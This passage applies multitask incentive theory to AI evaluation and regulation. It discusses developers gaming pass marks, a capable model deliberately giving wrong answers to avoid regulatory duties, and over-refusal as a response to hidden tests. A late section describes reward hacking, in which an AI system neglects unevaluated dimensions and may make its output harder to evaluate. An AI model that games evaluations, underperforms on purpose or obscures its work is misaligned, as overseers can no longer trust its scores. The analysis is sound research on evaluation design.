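B(t) − C(t) − ½·r·σ²·a²

The fixed amount b only determines how the two sides share this surplus. The best contract maximizes the surplus, given that the agent will choose the efforts that are best for itself.

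Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker may enjoy a job up to some limit, so the private cost C(t) does not have to rise from the first hour of work. The worker needs extra pay only to go beyond that limit. Someone on a fixed wage therefore still does some work, including work that nobody measures.

### The best incentive when the principal can measure only one task

In the derivation, B1 is the extra benefit from one more unit of effort on task 1, and C1 is the extra private cost. B2 and C2 are the same for task 2. C11 is the rate at which C1 rises as t1 grows, and C22 is the rate at which C2 rises as t2 grows. C12 is the rate at which the extra cost of effort on one task rises as effort on the other grows. The tasks are substitutes if C12 is positive and complements if it is negative.

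The agent adds effort to each task until the extra cost equals the extra pay. Task 1 pays a per unit and task 2 pays nothing, so

C1 = a and C2 = 0

The agent works on task 2 up to the point where more of it would become a burden.

Now suppose the principal raises a by a small amount da. Efforts change by dt1 and dt2. C2 has to stay at zero, which requires C12·dt1 + C22·dt2 = 0, and therefore

dt2 = −(C12/C22)·dt1

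This is effort substitution in symbols. For every unit of effort that the agent adds to the measured task, it withdraws C12/C22 units from the unmeasured one. The condition C1 = a must also continue to hold, and together the two conditions give the response of measured effort:

dt1 = da / (C11 − C12²/C22)

At the best incentive, a small change in a brings no further gain. Each extra unit on task 1 adds B1 − a to the surplus, each extra unit on task 2 adds B2, and the risk premium grows by r·σ²·a·da. So

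(B1 − a)·dt1 + B2·dt2 = r·σ²·a·da

Substituting for dt1 and dt2 and solving for a, which the paper calls a1, gives

a1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·σ²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the same equation from a general solution for any number of tasks by letting the noise on the second task become infinite.

The numerator is the value of a unit of measured effort, net of what it displaces. B1 is the direct gain, C12/C22 is the unmeasured effort lost, and B2 is the value of each lost unit. The denominator reduces the incentive because the agent bears risk. It grows with the agent's risk aversion, the noise in the signal, and the term in the inner brackets, which is the increase in a needed to obtain one more unit of measured effort. If an agent hardly responds to pay, a strong incentive mostly exposes it to risk, so the best incentive is weaker.

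If effort on one task doesn't affect the marginal cost of effort on the other, C12 is zero and the formula becomes B1/(1 + r·σ²·C11). This is the single-task result, and the principal can set the incentive without knowing anything about task 2. If C12 isn't zero, the principal also needs to know how much the unmeasured work is worth and how much of it the incentive will displace, and can't learn either from the score.

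The formula includes interactions between tasks in the agent's cost but not in the principal's benefit. Students may gain more from basic skills if they can also reason well, so teaching one may make teaching the other more valuable. But if the two compete for lesson time, a bonus for basic skills still takes time away from reasoning.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent has a motive of its own, perhaps professional pride, worth 1 for each unit of effort on either task. The cost of effort itself is ½(t1² + t2²) + ½·t1·t2. Private cost, net of the agent's own motive, is then

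C(t) = ½(t1² + t2²) + ½·t1·t2 − t1 − t2

Here C11 and C22 are 1 and C12 is ½, so the tasks are substitutes. The agent's two conditions become

t1 + ½·t2 = 1 + a

t2 + ½·t1 = 1

They give t1 = 2/3 + 4a/3 and t2 = 2/3 − 2a/3, up to a = 1, where unmeasured effort (t2) reaches zero. The last three columns of the table show the public's benefit from both tasks under different assumptions about what a unit of each is worth.

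| Incentive a on task 1 | Measured effort t1 | Unmeasured effort t2 | Benefit if the tasks are worth 1 and 1 | Benefit if worth 1 and 2 | Benefit if worth 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each extra unit of measured effort reduces unmeasured effort by half a unit. The incentive therefore helps the public if the unmeasured task is worth less than twice as much as the measured one, and harms the public if it is worth more. In the last column, the benefit falls by a quarter while the average score triples. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 2.00, so someone who checked only the score and the hours worked would conclude the policy had succeeded.

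The best incentive maximizes the benefit minus the agent's costs, so it may differ from the one with the largest benefit. If both tasks are worth 1 and there is no cost of risk, the formula gives 1 − ½ = 0.5. Raising the incentive from 0.5 to 1 would add 0.33 to the public's benefit but 0.5 to the agent's private cost. If r·σ² equals 1, the denominator is 1.75 and the best incentive falls to about 0.29.

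If the tasks are worth 1 and 3 and there is no risk, the formula gives an incentive of −0.5. The principal would ideally penalize good measured performance to push effort towards the other task. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this won't work if the agent can freely lower its score, because it would do so. The best feasible incentive is then zero, even if the score measures the first task perfectly.

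### Complements reverse the spillover

The sign of C12 determines the direction of the spillover. Effort on one task may make the other easier, as it might if preparing careful lessons in basic skills helps a teacher run better discussions. Changing +½·t1·t2 to −½·t1·t2 in the example represents this case by making C12 equal to −½. Efforts are then 2 and 2 without an incentive, and 3.33 and 2.67 at a = 1. If the tasks are worth 1 and 3, the benefit rises from 8.00 to 11.33.

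The unmeasured task now justifies a stronger incentive. If both tasks are worth 1 and risk costs nothing, the best incentive is 1.5, compared with 1 for unrelated tasks and 0.5 for the substitutes above. So the opponents of test-based pay were right only if the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's effort. The 1991 paper explains why it matters whether they compete, but does not estimate C12 for teachers or anyone else.

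### Weaker incentives

If the tasks are substitutes, the simplest remedy is to reward the measured task less, so that the agent gives up less reward by working on the other one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom take this remedy to its limit in their analysis of the home builder. Finishing on time is measurable, while courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are not. They assume that an hour on any of these activities is equally tiring, so the builder cares only about total hours. Suppose the builder is content to work 200 hours for a fixed fee. Without a bonus for speed, the builder will divide those hours as the owner wishes. With even a tiny bonus, an hour spent on details earns less than an hour spent on speed, so the builder spends all 200 on speed. The model also assumes that the job is worthless to the owner if the builder puts no effort into the unmeasured activities. The best bonus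 is therefore zero, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

The result is extreme because the tasks are perfect substitutes and the unmeasured one is indispensable. In the worked example, the tasks compete partly, so a small incentive displaces only a little effort.

Several patterns in contracts fit the theory. Buyers can specify and check the quality of commercial buildings, which are more standardized than home projects, so a bonus for punctuality is safer. Factories seldom pay workers by the piece, and those that do often inspect quality carefully. Franchisees of restaurant chains such as McDonald's pay the chain at most 10 percent of sales and keep the rest, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, so it has a reason to look after the business's reputation and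 equipment. A manager has no such stake, and a large sales bonus would draw the manager's attention away from reputation and equipment.

In a survey of the field, Prendergast (1999) states the general prediction that employers will typically not use explicit performance pay for complex jobs, where people have many opportunities to shift their effort. But the patterns Holmstrom and Milgrom describe have other possible explanations. For instance, they acknowledge that owners often change the design of a home project midway, which would cancel any deadline in the contract.

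### Limits on competing activities

The principal can also make a task more attractive by removing the alternatives. Many offices used to forbid personal telephone calls, which is easier to enforce than limiting them to 2 percent of working hours. In the model, such prohibitions substitute for incentive pay, and an employer should use them most when it cannot measure the main job well.

Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth $100 to the firm, and h hours of a side activity are worth 150h − 25h² dollars to her. Each additional hour of the side activity is worth less to her than the last, so she stops when another hour would bring her less than she would earn from the firm in that time.

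| Pay per extra hour worked for the firm | Hours on the side activity | Value to the employee | Loss to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 1.2 | $144 | $120 |
| $20 | 2.6 | $221 | $260 |

A good contract permits the side activity when incentives are strong, because its benefits then outweigh its drawbacks. When incentives are weak, the activity takes up too much time, so a good contract forbids it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a salesperson on commission should have more freedom during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. They interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure.

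However, banning an activity can mean losing a lot of value. In the model, whether an activity is worth banning depends on how much time it would attract, which is a poor guide to its value. It can therefore be optimal to ban the more valuable of two activities because people would spend too long on it.

### Separate jobs for measurable and unmeasurable work

The third remedy is to divide the work between people, because a bonus for measurable work can draw effort away from unmeasured work when one person does both. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a bonus based on test scores, while another taught higher-level thinking for a fixed wage. The first teacher would then have no unmeasured task to neglect.

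Holmstrom and Milgrom derive this arrangement from a model with two identical agents and many small tasks. They find that the principal should never make both agents responsible for the same task, because both would then bear the risk from its noisy signal. Even though the agents are identical, the principal should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest to measure. The agent with the easily measured tasks should have stronger incentives and work harder.

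Holmström and Milgrom call this a first pass and list its weaknesses. An employer often can't split the work so neatly. A factory worker who is paid for quantity can always save time by taking less care, and nobody else can supply the care she left out. The model also assumes that measurement errors in different tasks are independent. If the same luck affects several tasks, the principal might do better by dividing those tasks between agents and comparing the results, however easy or hard the tasks are to measure.

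Corts (2007) considers a workplace where each employee does both selling and customer care but is measured only on sales. Each employee is individually accountable, because pay depends only on that person's own work and some noise. But the firm can't use sales figures alone to change the balance between selling and care, so the multitask problem returns. To protect the unmeasured work, the firm has to divide the jobs by task.

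### Baker's measure of distortion

The principal must often choose between imperfect measures. In a related 1992 model by the economist George Baker, the available measure leads an agent to put effort in the wrong places. His later paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), describes any performance measure by two properties. Risk is the part of the measure that depends on noise, and distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the true benefit.

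Distortion has a geometric definition. Let f be a list of numbers showing how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the true benefit, and g a list showing how much it adds to the measure. Each list can be drawn as an arrow, and the distortion is the angle θ between the two arrows. At 0 degrees, the measure rewards every task in proportion to its value. At 90 degrees, it gives the agent no useful direction at all. In symbols,

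cos θ = (f·g) / (|f|·|g|)

where f·g means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows.

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows what the angle costs. Suppose the cost of each task is half the square of the effort, tasks don't affect each other's cost, and there is no cost of risk. With an incentive a, the agent's effort on each task is a times that task's entry in g. The surplus is

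a·(f·g) − ½·a²·(g·g)

The surplus is largest at a = (f·g)/(g·g), where it equals ½·(f·g)²/(g·g). If the principal could dictate effort, it would choose efforts equal to f and obtain a surplus of ½·(f·f). Dividing the first surplus by the second gives cos²θ, which is the share of the ideal surplus that the best contract on a distorted measure achieves. Baker had used the cosine itself, and Budde squared it to make it equal this share.

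If a test covers 3 of 10 equally valuable dimensions of quality, every entry in f is 1, while g has three 1s and seven 0s. Then f·g is 3, g·g is 3 and f·f is 10, so the share is 3²/(3·10), or 30 percent. The agent puts one unit of effort into each tested dimension and none into the rest. This produces a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1.5, whereas the ideal would be a benefit of 10 at a cost of 5.

A measure can also reward effort that is worth nothing. Suppose three kinds of drill raise the test score just as much but have no value outside the test. Then g·g doubles to 6, the share falls to 15 percent, and the best incentive falls from 1 to 0.5. If the principal overlooked the drills and left the incentive at 1, the agent would produce a benefit of 3 at a cost of 3, leaving no surplus.

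Gibbons uses Baker's framework to explain why a measure that has moved closely with true quality in the past can still create bad incentives. A division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price may be highly correlated because both rise in booms and fall in recessions. But earnings depend only on short-run actions, while the stock price also reflects long-run ones, so a manager paid by earnings would neglect the long run. A measure should be judged by whether it rewards the right actions, which past data can't show if the correlation comes mostly from outside events.

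The 30 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. In Budde's example, only the first of two tasks has any value, but the measure counts both equally. The angle is 45 degrees, so the formula predicts half the ideal surplus. If the tasks are complements, however, some effort on the second makes the first easier, so even an ideal plan would include both, and the true share in his example is three quarters. The relevant angle is between the efforts the measure produces and the ideal efforts. It equals Baker's angle only if the tasks are independent and equally difficult.

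### Unpaid effort and other assumptions

All of these results assume that pay rises in a straight line with the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom justified this assumption in an earlier paper, which showed that a straight line is the best contract when an agent adjusts its effort over time as results come in, because it gives the agent the same incentive at every moment. Gibbons thinks the more useful lesson is about contracts that don't follow a straight line. For example, a bonus for passing an annual hurdle, like a legal pass mark, gives the agent nothing more to gain once it has passed.

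Workers on a fixed wage may also have an incentive to raise their measured performance. Baker gave the example of a school system that tests its students but doesn't pay teachers by the scores, because doing so would encourage them to teach to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) object in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* that teachers may teach to the test anyway. The school may take good scores as a sign of a teacher's talent, which may lead to a higher salary later or a better choice of classes. This limits the first remedy, because removing the formal reward for a score may not remove everyone's interest in it.

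The most important assumption is that the agent does some unmeasured work even without an incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom state it in a footnote about teachers, who they assume will teach some higher-level thinking without a bonus. In single-task models, the amount of work people would do without an incentive hardly matters, but here it determines how much work an incentive can displace. In the model behind cos²θ, an agent without an incentive does nothing, so a distorted measure with a well-chosen incentive is never worse than no measure. It can be worse if the agent would do some work without an incentive.

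An agent that cares little about the unmeasured task does little of it even without an incentive, so there is little for an incentive to displace. Suppose the agent in the worked example has a motive of only 0.1 for each task instead of 1. Without an incentive it does 0.07 units of each. At a = 0.1 it does none of the unmeasured task, and a stronger incentive only adds measured effort, which reaches 1.1 units at a = 1. If each unit is worth 1 to the public for the measured task and 3 for the unmeasured task, the public's benefit is 0.27 without an incentive, 0.20 at a = 0.1 and 1.10 at a = 1. An incentive of 1 therefore roughly quadruples the public's benefit with this agent, whereas it reduced the benefit by a quarter with the first.

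This objection is sound when benefits are additive, as they are here. The unmeasured task would have to be worth more than about fifteen times the measured one before an incentive of 1 did harm. The objection is weaker if the unmeasured work is indispensable, as with the home builder, because even a small amount of that work may then support the value of everything else. A principal would also have trouble telling which kind of agent it has, since it cannot observe the unmeasured work.

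Recent theory treats the agent's motives as something an employer can choose. Chaigneau (2026) argues in *Misaligned Agents* that firms should hire managers biased towards whatever the firm measures poorly. The firm can then strongly reward what it measures well and rely on the manager's preferences to protect the rest. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies that pursue both profit and social impact. It adds that large profit bonuses need not mean that a manager cares only about money, since they may offset a strong interest in impact.

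The worked example shows the same effect if the agent's motive is 1 for the measured task and 2 for the unmeasured one. Without an incentive, the agent ignores the measured task and puts 2 units into the other. At a = 1, it puts 1.33 units into each. If the tasks are equally valuable, the public's benefit rises from 2.00 to 2.67. An employer can look for such a person when hiring, but a regulator has far less choice because it has to supervise whichever firms enter the market.

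## Theory: pass marks, secret tests and repeated testing

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent's pay rises with each unit of measured performance. AI testing mandates that attach consequences to a score usually set a single pass mark instead. A regulator can also publish the test in advance or keep it secret, and if it tests repeatedly, developers have time to learn what the test contains.

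### Cut-off scores

Suppose a chatbot needs 90 points to enter the market, and entry is worth 30 to its developer. Raising the score by e points costs e², so each further point costs more than the last. The developer will pay for extra points only if they bring the chatbot up to 90 and cost less than 30 in total. If the regulator instead paid 2 for every point, any developer would add exactly one point, whatever its chatbot's starting score.

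| Score without extra work | Cost of reaching 90 | Points added with a pass mark of 90 | Points added at 2 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 84 | 36 | 0 | 1 |
| 85 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 88 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pass mark draws extra effort only from developers less than about 5.5 points below it. The developer at 84 is too far below to try, and the developer at 96 already passes and has nothing to gain from a higher score.

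If tested and untested work are substitutes, the developers just below the pass mark are also the ones who neglect untested work. A developer at 96 is more like the home builder on a fixed fee, since the test gives it no reason to neglect anything. It could let its score slip to 90 and spend the time on something the test does not cover. A pass mark may therefore do less damage than payment per point if few developers are near it, and more if many are. Teachers face the same incentive when pupils are close to a pass mark, and school records can show whether teachers respond to it.

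Random error in the score makes the cutoff slightly less sharp. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 points. One more point of true quality then raises the chance of passing from 50 to 69 percent for a chatbot at 90, and from 2 to 7 percent for one at 86. For a chatbot at 80, the chance stays close to zero. This gives a developer slightly above the pass mark a reason to build a margin, but a developer far below it still has no reason to try.

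Luck also gives providers a reason to repeat a test. Under China's rules, at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 answers must be free of the listed risks. A model that gives acceptable answers 89 percent of the time would pass on about 17 percent of random samples. If its provider could draw five separate samples and report the best, it would pass about 60 percent of the time without changing the model.

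If a score of 90 instead triggered costly duties, developers just above it would want to lose a few points. Lowering a score may also be much easier than raising it, because a capable model can simply give wrong answers. If losing e points costs only e²/10, a developer would gain by avoiding duties that cost 30 for any model up to about 17 points above the trigger.

### When to announce the test

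A regulator that can test only part of a developer's work must decide whether to announce which part. The economist Edward Lazear (2006) analysed this choice in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If the police keep their positions secret, drivers slow down everywhere or nowhere, depending on whether the risk of a fine is worth taking.

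The same reasoning applies when a developer should guard against ten dangers but the regulator can test for only three. Guarding against each danger costs 1, and the developer pays a penalty for each test it fails. If the regulator names the three dangers, the developer guards against those three as long as the penalty exceeds 1. If the regulator picks three in secret, each danger has a 30 percent chance of being tested, so guarding against it is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds 3.33.

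| Penalty per failed test | Dangers guarded against if the regulator announces the tests | Dangers guarded against if the tests are secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |

Secret tests work much better than announced ones when the penalty is high. When it is moderate, developers facing a secret test neglect even the three dangers that an announced test would have covered. Lazear concluded that schools should tell pupils what the exam covers if they find learning hard, and tell them less if they learn easily. For AI developers, exclusion from a large market is a heavy penalty and favours secret tests, while a modest fine favours announced ones.

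*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) considers a principal that measures two tasks but hides how much each will count. Only the agent knows which task is easier for it. Suppose the agent has ten hours and earns 1.1 points an hour on the easy task and 1 point an hour on the hard one. If its pay depends on the average of the two scores, it spends all ten hours on the easy task and averages 5.5 points.

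Now suppose the principal will toss a coin afterwards and pay for only one task. Ten hours on the easy task would bring 11 points or nothing. The agent can be sure of 5.24 points by splitting its time almost equally. An agent that dislikes risk will probably accept the slightly lower average, and the principal gets work on both tasks.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer found that hidden weights produce more balanced effort but expose the agent to more risk for the same total effort. Hiding the weights is most attractive when the principal badly needs both tasks done and the agent only slightly prefers one. An agent indifferent to risk would spend all its time on the easy task even if the weights were hidden.

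Secrecy has a different drawback in banking. Regulators run stress tests, which use a statistical model to estimate whether a bank has enough capital to survive a severe recession. Leitner and Williams (2023) asked in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* whether regulators should reveal that model. Banks that know the model can choose investments whose risks it underestimates, but banks that don't know it may avoid investments that would benefit the public, for fear of failing the test.

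For example, a loan might earn a bank 1, while failing the test would cost it 5. If the bank thinks the loan has a 30 percent chance of making it fail, the expected cost is 1.5, so the bank does not lend, even if the loan is sound. If the regulator makes the test easier and the chance of failure falls to 10 percent, the expected cost is 0.5 and the bank lends, but riskier banks can also pass more easily. Leitner and Williams found that revealing some information can still be the better policy, for instance if a shortage of capital would not be very costly. An AI developer that feared a hidden safety test might similarly make its model refuse harmless questions.

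### A benchmark drawn at random

The closest theory to AI testing comes from *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues. The paper's footer names the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference, but this is not proof that the conference accepted it, so its results are best treated as those of a preprint.

The game has two players, an evaluator that acts for the public and a developer that wants a high score. F is the set of all tasks that matter, and |F| is their number. A model θ scores f(θ) on task f. The weight μ(f) measures how relevant the task is to society, for instance how often people would use the model for it, and the weights add up to 1. The public benefit is the weighted average of a model's scores on all tasks in F.

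Neither player knows every task. The evaluator knows some, and the developer may know others, such as safety problems it has found in private. The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator publishes how it will select tasks and calculate the score.
2. The developer chooses its model.
3. The evaluator selects the tasks and posts the score.

Truong and colleagues first prove that no published, fixed set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for the public if it leaves out part of F. The proof starts with a model that does not get the top score on the published test. It then adds an unpublished task, with the same social weight as every other task, on which this model's score is high enough to outweigh all the published tasks together. The developer still chooses a model with the top score on the published test, so the public gets a worse outcome than it could have.

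This worst-case result shows that a fixed test can always fail for some set of tasks, but not that it fails badly for the tasks that exist. If training for the published tasks also improves performance on the unpublished ones, the loss may be small.

Their alternative is for the evaluator to draw one task at random from those it knows, after the developer has committed to a model. The developer must then consider every task that might come up, and chooses the model with the best average score under its belief π(f) about how likely each task is.

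If the developer's beliefs match the social weights, it chooses the model that is best for the public. The distance between them is the total variation distance:

TV(μ, π) = ½ Σ |μ(f) − π(f)|

The sum runs over all tasks, and the distance ranges from 0 for identical weights to 1 for weights with no task in common. Let B be the largest possible gap between two models' scores on any one task. Regret is the public benefit lost because the developer did not choose the best model. Truong and colleagues prove that

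regret ≤ 4B·TV(μ, π)

On each task, the publicly best model can beat or trail the developer's choice by at most B. Its average lead under the developer's weights can't be positive, or the developer would have chosen it. Its average lead under the social weights is the regret, so regret can be large only if the two sets of weights differ a lot. This argument shows that regret is at most 2B·TV, half the published bound, because an average of numbers between −B and B can change by at most 2B·TV when the weights change.

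Regret cannot exceed B because the public benefit is an average of scores. The published bound is therefore informative only if the distance is below 1/4, and the tighter bound only if the distance is below 1/2.

The result depends heavily on what the developer believes about the evaluator. Suppose ten tasks matter equally and the evaluator can test only three of them. If the developer thinks all ten are equally likely to be tested, the distance is zero and it works on all ten, even though seven of them could never be tested. If it knows which three the evaluator can test, the distance is 0.7 and neither bound is useful. A risk-neutral developer would then maximize its average score on those three, as it would if the evaluator had published them.

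So the random draw helps only because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. It does not help with tasks the developer has not thought of. China's rules would allow little use of this method, because a provider that assesses its service in-house writes the test questions itself.

### Repeated tests and leakage

A score from a single task is also very noisy. If a model's scores vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, its score on one random task has a standard error of 0.3, while its average over 100 tasks drawn from a much larger pool has a standard error of about 0.03. A regulator that wants to decide market access fairly would need many tasks, but developers learn more about what it can test from each task it reveals.

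Truong and colleagues calculate how quickly this leakage weakens their guarantee. In each round, the evaluator draws k new tasks, scores the model on them and reveals them. After t rounds the developer has seen m = kt tasks. It starts with beliefs equal to the social weights and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Its new beliefs are a mixture:

π = [m/(m + |F|)] × (observed frequencies) + [|F|/(m + |F|)] × μ

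The distance from μ can be no larger than the share of the mixture that comes from observation. Therefore

regret ≤ 4B·m/(m + |F|)

With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 revealed per round, the bound grows as follows.

| Rounds | Tasks revealed | Published bound, as a multiple of B | Bound with the tighter constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
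| 33 | 330 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 34 | 340 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The published bound is informative only for the first 33 rounds, because regret cannot exceed B anyway. That is less than three years of monthly tests or eight months of weekly ones. The tighter constant extends this to 99 rounds. Regret is not necessarily large in later rounds, since the bound is only an upper limit.

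These figures also assume that the developer gives its original beliefs as much weight as |F| observations, here 1,000. The proof needs this assumption, but the theorem does not state it clearly. If the original beliefs had the weight of only 100 observations, the published bound would expire after three rounds.

The proposed remedy is for the evaluator to keep correcting its test. The evaluator looks for gaps between what it tests and what matters, perhaps through incident reports or audits, and each round moves a share ρ of the test's weight towards a gap. This makes the developer's older observations less useful. Replacing old questions with similar new ones would not be enough, because the developer would still learn which kinds of task the evaluator uses.

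Faster correction lets the evaluator reveal more tasks. The paper proposes a rule of thumb for the best number per round, which balances noise against leakage:

k* = σ·ρ·|F| / (√(ρ·|F|) − σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of scores across tasks, and the rule applies if ρ·|F| is larger than σ². With 1,000 tasks and σ = 0.5, the rule gives about two tasks per round if the evaluator corrects 1 percent of the test each time, and about five if the evaluator corrects 10 percent.

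### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues tested their theory on simulated developers. They estimated eight underlying skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers that 48 AI systems gave to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. They then built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew 90 of these tasks, which drew on only four of the skills. Each simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among the eight skills.

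When the evaluator published its tasks, the public benefit stayed below the optimum no matter how many it published, because the tasks tested only four of the eight skills. With a random draw, a developer that knew tasks from all eight skills and had enough of them to train on came close to the optimum, while a developer that knew tasks from fewer skills did less well.

In the repeated game, the loss grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator published many tasks and rarely updated them, which Truong and colleagues consider normal for many benchmarks.

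However, the losses from leakage were small. A plot of individual rounds goes up only to about 0.006. A map of cumulative losses includes a contour at 7.8 over 200 rounds, an average of about 0.04 per round. For comparison, the plotted public benefit in the one-round game ranges from roughly 0.25 to 0.55.

The rule of thumb for k performed unevenly. With 1 percent correction, it gave about 10 tasks per round, but 3 worked best in the simulation. With 10 percent correction, it gave about 12 and the best number was 34, though Truong and colleagues point out that a wide range of values did almost equally well.

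The simulation shows that the argument works with a realistic pattern of skills. It provides no evidence about how developers respond to secret tests, because the simulated developers follow the theory by construction. The paper also acknowledges that outsiders find it harder to audit a private benchmark or hold the evaluator to account, but it does not fully model this drawback.

### The AI model as the agent

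In all these theories the agent is a person or a company. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model with the AI system as the agent and its designer as the principal. The designer trains the system with an evaluation signal such as human ratings. Reward hacking means that the system gets a high score without doing what the designer wanted.

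The system divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, but the evaluation covers only K of them. Each dimension has a true value w to the designer, and each evaluated one has a weight r in the score. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation signal drives the system's behaviour. The system acts as if the value of each dimension were

λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it

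(1 − λ)w if it does not

Wang and Huang prove that the system will put too little effort into the dimensions outside the evaluation whenever λ is above zero. They also define a distortion index, which is the value the system acts on divided by the true value. They argue that designers could compute this index before release to see where to expect problems, because designers can often inspect the program that calculates the reward. Someone would still have to list the dimensions and estimate the value of each.

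Suppose there are two dimensions of equal value, the evaluation covers one, and w and r are both 1. The quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1.

| Influence of the evaluation signal (λ) | Effort on the evaluated dimension | Effort on the other dimension | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 |
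| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |

The first row shows how much the conclusion depends on the set-up. At λ = 0 the system acts on the designer's true values and behaves perfectly, so influence from an incomplete evaluation can only make it worse. The budget is also fixed, so evaluation cannot make the system work harder. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an incentive can increase total effort and may help the principal even if it displaces some unmeasured work. Wang and Huang rule this out, so their proof can show where the distortion will occur but not whether a designer would be better off without the evaluation.

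Their second result concerns systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each tool adds a dimension to check, and each pair of tools may add another. If every pair does, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluator that ran five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. These percentages count all dimensions equally, though many pairs of tools may hardly matter.

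Wang and Huang also distinguish two regimes. In the "Goodhart regime", the system shifts effort towards what the evaluation covers but leaves the evaluation intact. In the "Campbell regime", it spends some effort on making its output harder to evaluate, so the evaluation effectively covers less. They conjecture that a system moves from the Goodhart to the Campbell regime once it becomes capable enough, and that the designer might then be worse off with a more capable system.

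They support this with a partial analysis and say that they have not proved it. The names also fit only loosely, because Campbell expected more corruption when people relied more on an indicator for decisions, whereas Wang and Huang's threshold depends on the agent's capability.

### Compulsory staged testing without gaming

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are much more favourable to mandatory testing. In their model, a developer has finished an AI product that may harm people who don't use it. Nobody knows how serious the harm will be, and the developer is more optimistic about it than the rest of society. Releasing the product to a limited number of users may reveal more about the harm, and a larger trial is more likely to do so.

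The developer also gives too little weight to the harm. Suppose each licence is worth 10 to its user, and the population is 99 households plus the developer. If a licence imposes the same expected harm on all 100, society gains only if that harm is below 0.1 per person. The developer charges the user 10 and considers only the harm to itself, so without regulation it would release the product even if the expected harm were 9 per person.

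Economists often recommend a tax equal to the damage. In this model, such a tax works if the developer and society have the same expectations. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and takes too much risk. The regulator could correct for the optimism if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, because that would lower its tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule achieves the best outcome without this information. In the first stage, the regulator either allows full release or limits the product to a trial. In the second, it uses the trial results to approve or withdraw the product. The regulator caps the trial's size because the trial itself can harm people, and an optimistic developer would test on too many users.

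The model makes a good case for gathering information before a wide release, but it leaves out gaming. The product is finished before the trial begins, and any results are a public signal that the developer cannot influence. The developer therefore has no way to train for the test or neglect what the test omits. The second stage is in effect a pass mark, so if developers could influence the results, those close to the mark would have the strongest reason to do so.

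### Weak safety rules that backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a pass mark can reduce safety even if nobody games the test. Its model has two companies. A general developer builds an AI model to a certain level of safety, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

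In their main example, revenue equals the safety of the final product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows the results if the companies split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety added by the general developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
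| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the general developer invests in safety because the specialist would not make up the whole difference if the general developer stopped. If the law sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist, the general developer can invest nothing, because the specialist must then reach 0.49 alone. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in the market.

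In this example, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. The most harmful minimum is just above 0.375, where final safety falls by a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the general developer prefers to keep investing. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of this one-dimensional model where both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak minimum reduces safety.

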